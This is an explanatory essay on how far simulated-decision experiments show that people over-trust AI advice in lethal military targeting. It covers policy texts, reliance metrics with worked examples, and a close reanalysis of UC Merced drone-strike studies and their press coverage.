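# Human trust in AI recommendations for lethal military decisions: what simulated-decision experiments can and cannot show

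## AI advice in targeting and why trust in it is studied

Armed forces use AI decision-support systems to help them choose what to strike. This software analyses data and recommends an identification, a target or an action. Under military policy, a person, known as the human in the loop, must approve each recommendation before it takes effect and is expected to catch the software's errors. Researchers test this arrangement by giving people simulated strike or identification decisions, along with AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they follow the advice. Many participants are students or online volunteers with nothing at stake, so it is unclear how far the results hold for trained personnel in war.

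In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe most AI systems that advise militaries on targeting as still in development, but list several already in use, including Israel's Lavender, Ukraine's Delta and the American Maven Smart System.

### Where the recommendation enters

A strike comes at the end of a series of steps that soldiers call the kill chain. Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, reduces the chain to identifying, tracking and engaging a target. Dividing it into five steps shows more clearly where software is used. The first step is sensing, in which a drone might film a road while radar covers the same area. In the identification step, image-recognition software labels one of the vehicles a rocket launcher. The software, or an analyst working with it, then nominates the vehicle by adding it to a list of proposed targets. An officer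 with the authority to do so approves or rejects the entry, and a crew carries out the strike only after approval.

AI advice can enter at identification or at nomination. Either way, it normally reaches the officer before they have decided anything, and it covers only part of the decision. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises the law of armed conflict as requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Even if the AI correctly labels an object a rocket launcher, striking it may be unlawful if it stands beside a crowded clinic.

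A weapon that selects its own targets has no such approval step. A United Nations group of governmental experts has discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and agreed on a description of them on 4 September 2026. According to the description, which Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), such a weapon is capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A remotely operated drone is the opposite, since its operator may make every decision about targets and force. AI decision support lies between the two, with software doing much of the identifying and some of the selecting, and a human making the final decision.

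The border is unclear. Sari points out that the UN description depends on what a combination of components can do. An analytical engine that feeds its output to a weapon could therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon system, even though it is not itself a weapon. Human behaviour can also blur the border. If an officer approves every nomination without looking, the approval delays the strikes but does not change which targets are hit. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

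An officer who reviews software's target nominations reduces the share of mistaken strikes only by rejecting mistaken nominations at a higher rate than valid ones. Requiring an officer's approval doesn't ensure this, and neither does general scepticism. In a hypothetical case, the software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are mistakes. An officer who approves everything lets all 100 through. A second officer, who distrusts the software, rejects a fifth of its nominations at random. That blocks 20 mistakes but also rejects 180 valid targets, and one strike in ten is still a mistake. A third officer rejects 80 of the mistaken nominations and only 20 of the valid ones, which reduces the share of mistaken strikes to about 2 per cent.

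### Rules that rest on human judgment

Governments have still built their rules around this person. The main American text is the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level fits every case. As the defence-analysis site War on the Rocks points out, the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

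The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, which Just Security roughly equates with weapons that have a human in the loop. These include munitions that use autonomous functions against targets a human has identified. But the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, that excludes software that ranks targets on a screen and fires nothing. The directive would then govern the missile and the judgment of the person who releases it, but not the software whose recommendation that person is considering.

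Softer guidance fills some of the gap. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, published a survey of how project teams were following the memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the survey covered officials on 10 AI projects, whose uses included target identification. Most teams had taken at least initial steps, and some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, at 10 of more than 300 projects, and the answers were self-reported.

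Congress may give the human-judgment standard more legal weight. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the "appropriate levels" requirement into its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The requirement's wording would remain as flexible as before.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is probably the international text that bears most directly on advisory software. It is non-binding, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under its training provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's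 output replace one's own checking. The provision covers military AI in general, so it applies whether or not the software is part of a weapon.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) took up the same problem. Its May 2025 draft called on states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks, recorded a later change in the language on bias to "prevent and mitigate", and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, applies that wording to automation bias. The change may matter because detecting a bias requires a state to measure it somehow, whereas the state could point to a training course as prevention.

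It is less clear whether the December clause on automation bias survived. During the group's last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging delegates to keep the draft's references to bias. The group then adopted its final report by consensus. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told delegates that the report requires control and human judgment and includes a broad range of risk-mitigation measures, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what delegations cut at the end, including references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Neither that list nor the chair's summary mentions automation bias.

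States also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye stated at the United Nations that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons or with AI advice to humans.

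### Trust, reliance and the ways they fail

In these texts, *trust* and *reliance* have technical meanings that differ from their everyday ones. *Trust* is an attitude, a belief about how well the system will perform. An officer who thinks the launcher-detection software is usually right trusts it. *Reliance* is the observable act of following a recommendation, so the officer relies on the software when he approves its nomination, whatever he privately thinks of it. An officer with thirty seconds to decide may approve a nomination from software he doubts, while another who trusts the software may still check every frame. In most experiments, researchers observe reliance and infer trust from it.

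An analyst who stops studying the footage once a label appears on it is showing *automation bias*, the tendency that the declaration warns of. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when the officer approves a strike on a farm truck that the software has labelled a launcher. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when the analyst misses a real launcher because the software did not flag it.

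*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice even though following it would improve the decision. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

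The Vincennes case shows that relying too little on automation can be as deadly as relying on it too much, but researchers have worried more about automation bias. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to how AI now fails, often by giving a plausible false answer and seldom by obviously breaking down. Better software does not necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This may be because people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, and so miss its rare errors.

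### Judging, taking advice and judging again

Researchers can't test in war whether wrong advice causes wrong strikes, because they would have to assign good and bad recommendations at random to officers choosing real targets, which no ethics board or commander could permit. Records of past strikes are a poor substitute. Militaries keep them secret, and as A News observes, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Who or what was at the target also often remains in dispute, so researchers can't always tell whether a strike was wrong. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the right answer from the start.

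In a common design, participants look at an image or a scenario and make a first judgment, such as whether a vehicle is hostile or civilian. They then receive advice, which is correct on some trials and wrong on others, and judge again, either keeping or changing their first answer. Kahn and colleagues used this sequence in a target-identification task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst.

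With two possible answers, the informative trials are those in which the advice contradicts the first judgment:

| First judgment | Advice | Second judgment | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changed to wrong | Error of commission |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Bad advice rejected |
| Wrong | Right | Changed to right | Good advice used |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Good advice rejected, possibly algorithm aversion |

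Researchers use such trials to calculate a reversal rate, the share of trials in which a participant changes their first answer after receiving advice. The rate alone doesn't separate good changes from bad ones, so a high rate may reflect either gullibility or good judgment. Researchers can learn little from trials in which the advice agrees with the first answer, because a participant who keeps that answer may have relied on the advice or ignored it.

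The human analyst in Kahn and colleagues' version serves as a comparison, since people vary in how readily they take advice from anyone. If participants follow wrong advice equally often from an algorithm and from an analyst, the experiment is evidence of deference to advice in general rather than to machines in particular.

The first judgment gives researchers a baseline for each participant, which is the design's main strength, but it also makes the task less like that of an officer in the kill chain. Because advice follows every first judgment, the basic version can detect errors of commission but has no good way to detect errors of omission, which happen when the machine gives no prompt. The officer also typically sees the software's label before forming a view, while the participant commits to an answer before any advice appears. People may well defend an answer they have already given,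 in which case the design would understate how readily an officer goes along with the machine.

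## When following an AI's advice counts as over-trust

A changed answer can show over-trust or good judgment, depending on how accurate the participant and the AI are and what the participant could have known about either. Someone who can barely tell a rocket launcher from a farm truck should switch often, but an expert should rarely switch unless the AI is even more accurate. *Calibrated reliance* means following advice when, and only when, it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment.

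### A rule for two possible answers

Suppose a participant must call each vehicle hostile or civilian, and that half are hostile. She is right with probability p and believes the AI is right with probability a, whichever kind of vehicle it is. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that the images she finds hard are no harder than others for the software. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Either she is right and the AI wrong, with probability p(1 − a), or the reverse, with probability (1 − p)a. Her chance of being right after a disagreement is therefore

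p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

Suppose her accuracy p is 0.7 and the AI's accuracy a is 0.8. Over 100 vehicles, both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6. She alone is right on 14 and the AI alone on 24, so when they disagree, her chance of being right is 14 out of 38, or about 0.37, and she should switch to the AI's answer. If a is only 0.6, that chance rises to about 0.61 and she should keep her own answer. Her chance of being right after a disagreement exceeds one half exactly when p exceeds a, so she should side with whichever of the two is more accurate.

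A participant who follows this rule perfectly will still make errors of commission. With a = 0.8, she should switch on all 38 disagreements, and 14 of those switches replace a right answer with a wrong one. Her accuracy still rises from 70 to 80 per cent. A researcher who counted only the 14 bad switches would conclude that she had severe automation bias, even though she had done as well as her information allowed.

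People are surer of some images than others, so p should be the participant's confidence in the case at hand. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives a cutoff at which a worker who wants to be accurate switches to the AI's answer: when her confidence is at or below the AI's accuracy. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time on average, but is 95 per cent sure about a tank in open ground, should keep that answer when an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees. The AI's confidence also matters. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a less accurate AI can sometimes help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

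The best cutoff also depends on whether workers are judged for relying on AI. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, an evaluator may mark them down for it, which lowers the best cutoff below the AI's accuracy. A worker then keeps some of her answers even though she thinks the AI is more likely to be right. A low reversal rate may therefore reflect concern for reputation rather than distrust of the AI.

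### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far the rule treats all errors as equal, which is hard to accept when one error kills a civilian and the other lets an enemy go. Let C be the harm of killing a civilian and M the harm of missing an enemy. If the target is hostile with probability q, striking has an expected harm of (1 − q)C and holding fire has an expected harm of qM. Striking is better only if q exceeds C / (C + M). If the two harms are equal, this threshold is 0.5. If killing a civilian is, for example, four times as bad as missing an enemy, the threshold is 0.8.

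The participant with p = 0.7 again has an AI with a = 0.8. She judges a vehicle civilian and the AI labels it hostile. The probability that it is hostile is about 0.63, which justifies switching to the AI's answer if the two possible errors are equally bad, but not if striking a civilian vehicle is four times as bad as sparing a hostile one. At that four-to-one ratio, the AI would have to be right slightly more than 90 per cent of the time to justify a strike against her judgment.

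Now suppose that she judges the vehicle hostile and a weaker AI, with a = 0.6, labels it civilian. She is still likelier to be right than the AI, but the probability that the vehicle is hostile is only 0.61, so she should hold fire. In effect she follows an adviser less accurate than she is. (Her own judgment, at 0.7, would not have justified a strike to begin with.)

Because mistakenly killing a civilian is worse than mistakenly sparing an enemy, participants should accept the AI's "civilian" label readily but its "hostile" label only on strong evidence. If an experiment awards one point per correct answer, both errors count equally, perhaps unintentionally. A participant with ordinary moral views will then appear to trust the AI too little when it recommends striking and too much when it recommends restraint.

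Overall accuracy can hide this kind of shift. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from how much evidence the person requires before choosing one. An AI system's design can change how much evidence people require without visibly changing accuracy or agreement, and the study found that domain experts were not immune. For example, people using two different targeting displays could make the same number of mistakes, but mostly miss enemies with one display and mostly kill civilians with the other.

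A high threshold also makes the assumption that half the vehicles are hostile matter more. If only 10 in 100 are hostile, an AI that correctly classifies 80 per cent of each kind will flag 8 hostile vehicles and 18 civilian ones. Its "hostile" label is then correct 31 per cent of the time, even though the system is 80 per cent accurate overall. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how such imbalances combine with people's tendency to neglect base rates, meaning how common each kind of case is.

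It is also doubtful that the officer's and the software's errors are independent, since both may well be looking at the same blurry footage. Suppose again that p = 0.7, a = 0.8 and half the vehicles are hostile. If errors are independent, both are right on 56 vehicles in 100, and a target that both call hostile is hostile about 90 per cent of the time. If they tend to fail on the same images, so that both are right on 68 in 100, the figure drops to 79 per cent, just short of the four-to-one threshold. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who overlook such overlap and count the same evidence twice, which economists call correlation neglect. In the model, a weak AI whose information overlaps moderately with its user's can make decisions worse than no AI at all.

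### Whose knowledge sets the standard

The experimenter knows which advice was wrong and usually how often the AI errs, but the participant may know neither. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards that researchers often conflate. Following advice is appropriate under the *outcome-graded* standard if the advice turns out to be right, and under the *strategy-graded* standard if the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

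Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60 per cent of the time, advised by an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the one occasion when it fails, the decision counts as over-reliance under the outcome standard. They find this absurd, and they also object that applying the standard can lead to opposite judgements of indistinguishable cases. Two loan applicants may look identical on paper and receive the same recommendation, yet one repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard, or measuring how well the person and the AI perform together.

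The strategy standard still leaves open whose expectation counts, the experimenter's or the participant's. In one series of simulated drone-strike experiments, the robot adviser answered at random, which with two options means a = 0.5. Given what the experimenter knows, anyone who can do better than chance should ignore the robot. A participant with p = 0.7 who believes that a = 0.8 over-trusts the robot, because she overestimates its accuracy, but given that belief she is right to switch every time it disagrees with her.

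Whether a participant's belief about the AI's accuracy is reasonable depends on the evidence she had. If feedback over twenty trials shows that the AI is often wrong and she still rates its accuracy at 0.8, she has misjudged it. If the experimenter introduces it as a capable system and gives no feedback, she has mostly taken the experimenter's word. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking participants, before any advice appears, how accurate they expect the AI and themselves to be.

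There is still a good argument for keeping the experimenter's standard. Officers also trust software largely on someone else's word, and a mistaken strike harms a civilian just as much when the officer's belief was reasonable. The real accuracy of the advice is what matters when judging whether human approval catches errors. But whether people defer irrationally to machines depends on what they believe, so an experiment that never measured their beliefs provides little evidence about it.

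### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to score a whole experiment. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that the two most common approaches were used in ten studies each. The first checks only whether people end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, regardless of their first answer. The second, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, counts only cases where the participant's first answer disagrees with the advice, and it produces two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often participants switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

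Ideally both rates would be 1, but nobody can achieve that without some way of telling good advice from bad. The participant with p = 0.7 who correctly switches on every disagreement with an 80-per-cent-accurate AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. These rates describe her behaviour accurately but don't show whether she could have done better.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure over-reliance by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer. The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's recommendation, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person who follows the AI more often than this over-relies, and one who follows it less often under-relies. The payoff can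 weight errors differently, so the method could account for the harm done by a strike. However, the ideal decision-maker knows the true statistics of the task, which a participant may have had no chance to learn.

Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall in performance into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* from following it on the wrong cases. Discrimination loss can be large. Suppose the participant in the running example switches to the AI's answer in 24 of her 38 disagreements with it, the same number in which the AI is right. She gets about 76 answers in 100 right if she picks those 24 at random and 94 if she picks them perfectly, though her reversal rate is 24 per cent in both cases.

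Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so warning them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

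A reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews found that the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten their performance in every condition. Even an ideal combination of the two would barely have improved on the AI alone. Such an experiment can't reveal much about whether people make useful overseers, because they have almost nothing to add. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to check for this by calculating the most that one source of information could add to decisions already made with another.

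How people behave in practice is clearer from Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, who pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on such matters as skin cancer, deepfakes and the risk of rearrest. They write final accuracy as

pa + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)aH,

where H is the share of right advice that people adopt when it contradicts them and F is the share of wrong advice that they adopt when it contradicts them. The formula assumes that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. Across the datasets H was only 34 per cent. People kept a right answer against wrong advice 80 per cent of the time, so F was about 20 per cent.

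With p = 0.7 and a = 0.8, those rates give a final accuracy of about 75 per cent, better than working alone but worse than always switching. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and also take too little advice. None of the ten datasets involved a military task, but they give us reason not to assume that people usually err by relying on advice too much.

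### How the denominator changes the headline

Researchers can describe the same behaviour with very different percentages, depending on which trials they use as the denominator. In an invented experiment of 100 trials, with the same results as the running example, the participant and the AI are both right on 56 trials, only the participant is right on 14, only the AI is right on 24, and both are wrong on 6. Participants keep their answer whenever the AI agrees and switch to the AI's answer on half of the disagreements, which corrects 12 wrong answers and replaces 7 right ones with wrong ones.

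| What the researcher reports | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed, of all trials | 19 of 100 | 19% |
| Answers changed, of disagreements | 19 of 38 | 50% |
| Wrong advice followed, of all wrong advice | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Wrong advice followed, where the first answer was right | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Changes for the worse, of all changes | 7 of 19 | 37% |
| Changes for the worse, of all trials | 7 of 100 | 7% |
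| Right advice rejected, of all right advice | 12 of 80 | 15% |
| Right advice rejected, where the first answer was wrong | 12 of 24 | 50% |

A journalist could truthfully report that people followed 65 per cent of the AI's wrong advice, or that its advice changed only 7 per cent of decisions from right to wrong. Overall, accuracy rose from 70 to 75 per cent. If both kinds of error are equally bad, these participants relied on the AI too little, because always following its advice would have raised accuracy to 80 per cent.

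The gap between 65 and 50 per cent comes from the six trials on which the participant's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong. Raees and Papangelis show that researchers treat such trials inconsistently. An older convention counts them as over-reliance because the final answer matches wrong advice, while the measure from Schemmer and colleagues leaves them out. Leaving them out seems right for measuring the effect of the advice, because these participants were wrong before they saw it.

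The experimenter also controls how much of the advice is wrong. Suppose the AI in the invented experiment is right only half the time, and participants still switch to its answer in half of the cases where they disagree with it. Now 70 per cent of the changes are for the worse, and accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent, even though the participants have behaved exactly as before. To compare groups, such as cadets and members of the public, researchers also need to know each group's unaided accuracy, because the less accurate group should switch more often.

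Combined scores can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that they got better at spotting errors. Change in accuracy has the same weakness, since it can rise just because people follow a good AI more often.

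When answers lie on a scale, researchers can use *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards the AI's answer. Someone who puts the chance that a vehicle is hostile at 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 80 and moves to 60 has shifted halfway towards the AI's answer. The measure detects influence too weak to change a yes-or-no answer, but a large shift may be towards either good or bad advice.

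When the AI agrees with a participant and she keeps her answer, confidence ratings can reveal over-trust that a count of reversals would miss. A participant with p = 0.7 who hears an independent, 80-per-cent-accurate AI agree should become about 90 per cent confident. If she becomes 99 per cent confident, she is relying on the AI too heavily. But ratings of confidence and trust record participants' impressions, and Raees and Papangelis caution that people can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

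Questionnaires are an even less direct measure of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on the AI correlated only moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation.

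## The drone-strike experiments with students and online volunteers

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the University of California, Merced, in which 558 people controlled a simulated armed drone with advice from a robot that answered at random. Participants changed their identification of the target in most of the cases where the robot disagreed with them, which made them less accurate. The researchers concluded that people have a "strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI" in life-or-death decisions. The participants did defer to a useless adviser, but it is much less clear that doing so was a mistake, given what the researchers had let them know.

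The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work. In *How I AI*, an undated UC Merced interview, Colin Holbrook says his interest in the subject began at Air Force research briefings, where he heard about plans for drone swarms with a human operator "in the loop". As a psychologist, he found the idea frightening.

### One trial from start to finish

Participants first watched a slideshow explaining that some of the drone's destinations held violent enemies, such as members of ISIS, and others held civilian allies. The slides included pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The researchers urged participants to take the task as seriously as possible. They also explained that enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing.

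The robot then introduced itself and said that it was programmed to process this kind of imagery, that it could make mistakes, and that the participant would make the final decisions. In a single practice trial, the researchers had programmed it to agree with the participant's answer.

Each of the 12 real trials went as follows:

1. Eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flashed up one after another for 650 milliseconds each, a little over five seconds in all. Four carried a tick, meaning enemies, and four a tilde, meaning allies.
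2. One of the eight photographs came back without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted.
3. The participant said whether that photograph had carried the enemy or the ally symbol, and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely").
4. The robot gave its own opinion, for example that it thought the image had contained an enemy tick.
5. The participant answered again and gave a second confidence rating.
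6. The robot reacted to the second answer. It might say "Thank you for changing your mind" or "I still think these are allies".
7. The participant fired a missile or withdrew. After a launch, an animation showed the site exploding.

The robot disagreed with the participant's first answer on exactly half of the trials, in a fixed order, regardless of whether that answer was right. With two possible answers, this made the robot right half the time, no better than chance. Participants did not know this, and they received no feedback during the simulation on whether they or the robot had been right.

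The researchers had also pilot-tested the images to make the task hard enough that participants would have some reason to defer to the robot, but not so hard that they would feel lost and have no reason to resist it. This was sensible for an experiment comparing different robots, since a very easy or very hard task would have hidden any difference between them. But it means the overall rate of deference partly reflects how hard the researchers chose to make the task.

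### Two samples and four robots

The first experiment tested whether a robot in the room would be more persuasive than one on a screen. In a laboratory, 135 undergraduates took part for course credit. Their average age was 21, and 78.5 per cent were female. Sixty-six sat two metres from a life-sized humanoid robot with moving arms and a projected face. The other 69 saw the same robot as an animation on the wall, at the same height and with the same gestures and speech.

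The researchers recruited participants for the second experiment online through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. The final sample was 423 people in the United States, with an average age of 42, and each received $4.50. The paper mentions no bonus for accuracy in either experiment. This time they compared an animated humanoid, a box-like machine with cameras that spoke the same lines, and a quieter version of the same machine. The quiet machine explained the task aloud but afterwards gave its opinions only in a text box and never reacted to the participant's choices.

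### How often people gave way

The main results were similar in the two experiments:

| | Students | Online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answer reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answer reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Strike decision contrary to the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Second answer right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
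| Second answer right on all trials (arithmetic, not a published figure) | about 63% | about 53% |

The volunteers' 41.3 per cent is worse than guessing, even though the robot was right half the time overall, because the robot was right less often when it disagreed with them. Most of their first answers were correct, and the robot was necessarily wrong whenever it contradicted a correct answer. Its advice to the volunteers was therefore wrong in about 65 per cent of the disagreement trials, and a volunteer of average accuracy who always deferred to the robot would have got only 35 per cent of those trials right.

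Holbrook and colleagues report the fall in accuracy only for disagreement trials. The estimate for all trials in the last row is the average of accuracy on the half where the robot agreed and the half where it disagreed. Participants almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with, so their accuracy on the agreement half must have stayed close to its starting level. The average is about 63 per cent for the students (72.1 and 53.8) and about 53 per cent for the volunteers (65.0 and 41.3). This assumes that first answers were equally accurate on both halves, which is likely because the robot disagreed regardless of whether the first answer was correct. The robot's advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points for the students and about 12 for the volunteers. If participants had always followed the robot, accuracy in both groups would have fallen to 50 per cent.

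The volunteers were worse at the task than the students, perhaps because they used home computers with screens of different sizes. People who are worse at a task have more reason to take advice, so the results don't show that the volunteers were more gullible.

Participants' decisions on whether to strike closely followed their identification of the target. Among students, the decision went against the first answer slightly more often than the second identification did (61.9 against 58.3 per cent). Some participants may have yielded to the robot's second objection, which came before the decision. Others may still have identified the target as an enemy but not wanted to fire.

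Participants were less willing to abandon an "ally" answer than an "enemy" answer. The odds of reversing the identification were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy" as after "ally" in both experiments, and for the decision to strike the ratio was a little over 2. These figures are rough conversions from the published regression coefficients. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people in real operations might also be less susceptible to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to refrain. If so, a count of all reversals would overstate how easily a machine's advice can lead someone to kill a civilian. One would also expect this asymmetry from people who think killing a civilian is worse than sparing an enemy, even though the slideshow had tried to make the two errors equally serious.

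### Confidence and the robot's appearance

In both experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed with them became about 16 points more confident on the 100-point scale. The robot's agreement was random, so it gave them no information about whether they were right. In a real chain of decisions, this unearned confidence could matter, for example if it determined whether an officer asked for a second look at the footage.

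When the robot disagreed and participants kept their original choice, confidence fell by 9 points among the students and 8 among the volunteers. Participants who switched were not very confident in their new choice. The students' average confidence was 49 before switching and 48 afterwards, and the volunteers' rose only from 50 to 54.

People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. The ratings were generally high, around 4 on a five-point scale, including for the box with the text display.

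The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to how often students reversed their answers or how their confidence changed. But with 135 students, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. Converted to odds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the robot's disagreement ranges from a quarter as strong to about three times as strong when the robot was in the room as when it was not.

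Humanlike behaviour had a small effect in the larger online sample. Volunteers reversed their identifications in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9 per cent with the talking box and 65.1 per cent with the quiet box. The humanoid's body and face seem to have given it no more influence than the talking box. For strike decisions, the difference between the humanoid and the quiet box was of borderline statistical significance, and the talking box did not differ significantly from the quiet one.

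Social pressure from the robot during the trials can account for only a few percentage points of the rate at which participants gave in. The humanoid repeated its objections and thanked people for giving in, which might have swayed a polite student. The quiet box did neither, and participants still gave in to it in almost two-thirds of disagreements.

These differences may be larger in other tasks. UC Merced's *How I AI* describes later work in Holbrook's laboratory, in which people in simulated fires and shootings were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. Holbrook and colleagues had already proposed that trust depends on whether an agent's features seem to fit the task, and a box with cameras seems well suited to classifying images.

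### Two-thirds of cases, not two-thirds of people

The paper's figure is the share of cases in which subjects reversed their decision after the robot disagreed. It can't be converted into a share of people without knowing how the reversals were distributed among subjects. But the university's press release, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), said that about two-thirds of people had let a robot change their minds, and The Engineer, a trade magazine, wrote that two-thirds of subjects had allowed the AI to influence their decisions.

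Each participant faced six disagreements. If every participant had given way with a probability of two-thirds each time, independently of the other times, more than 99 per cent would have changed their minds at least once. If instead two-thirds of them had always given way and the rest never had, exactly two-thirds would have done so. Both patterns produce the same overall rate of giving way, two-thirds. A military that found the second pattern might try to select officers who resist bad advice, but selection would achieve nothing under the first.

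The release also gave a misleading account of accuracy. UC Merced wrote that first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and that final choices "fell to about 50%". Medindia, a health news site, reproduced the passage word for word. The fall to around 50 per cent applies only to the trials where the robot disagreed. Over all trials, the students ended at about 63 per cent by the estimate above, so the drop given in the release is more than twice their estimated drop. For the volunteers, "about 50%" happens to be close to the overall estimate of 53 per cent.

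A third difference is what participants heard about the robot. UC Merced emphasised that they deferred to it despite being told that the machines had limited capabilities. Participants did hear that the robot could be wrong, but the robot also told them it was programmed to process this kind of image, which is a fairly strong reason to listen to it.

### Whether deferring was a mistake

Participants would have done better if they had ignored the robot. Whether they should have known this depends on how accurate they believed the robot and they themselves were, and on whether they had any chance to learn that those beliefs were wrong.

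After the trials in the online experiment, the volunteers rated how capable the robot and they themselves were of doing this particular task. On average, they gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". Given those ratings, it is surprising that they kept their own answers a third of the time.

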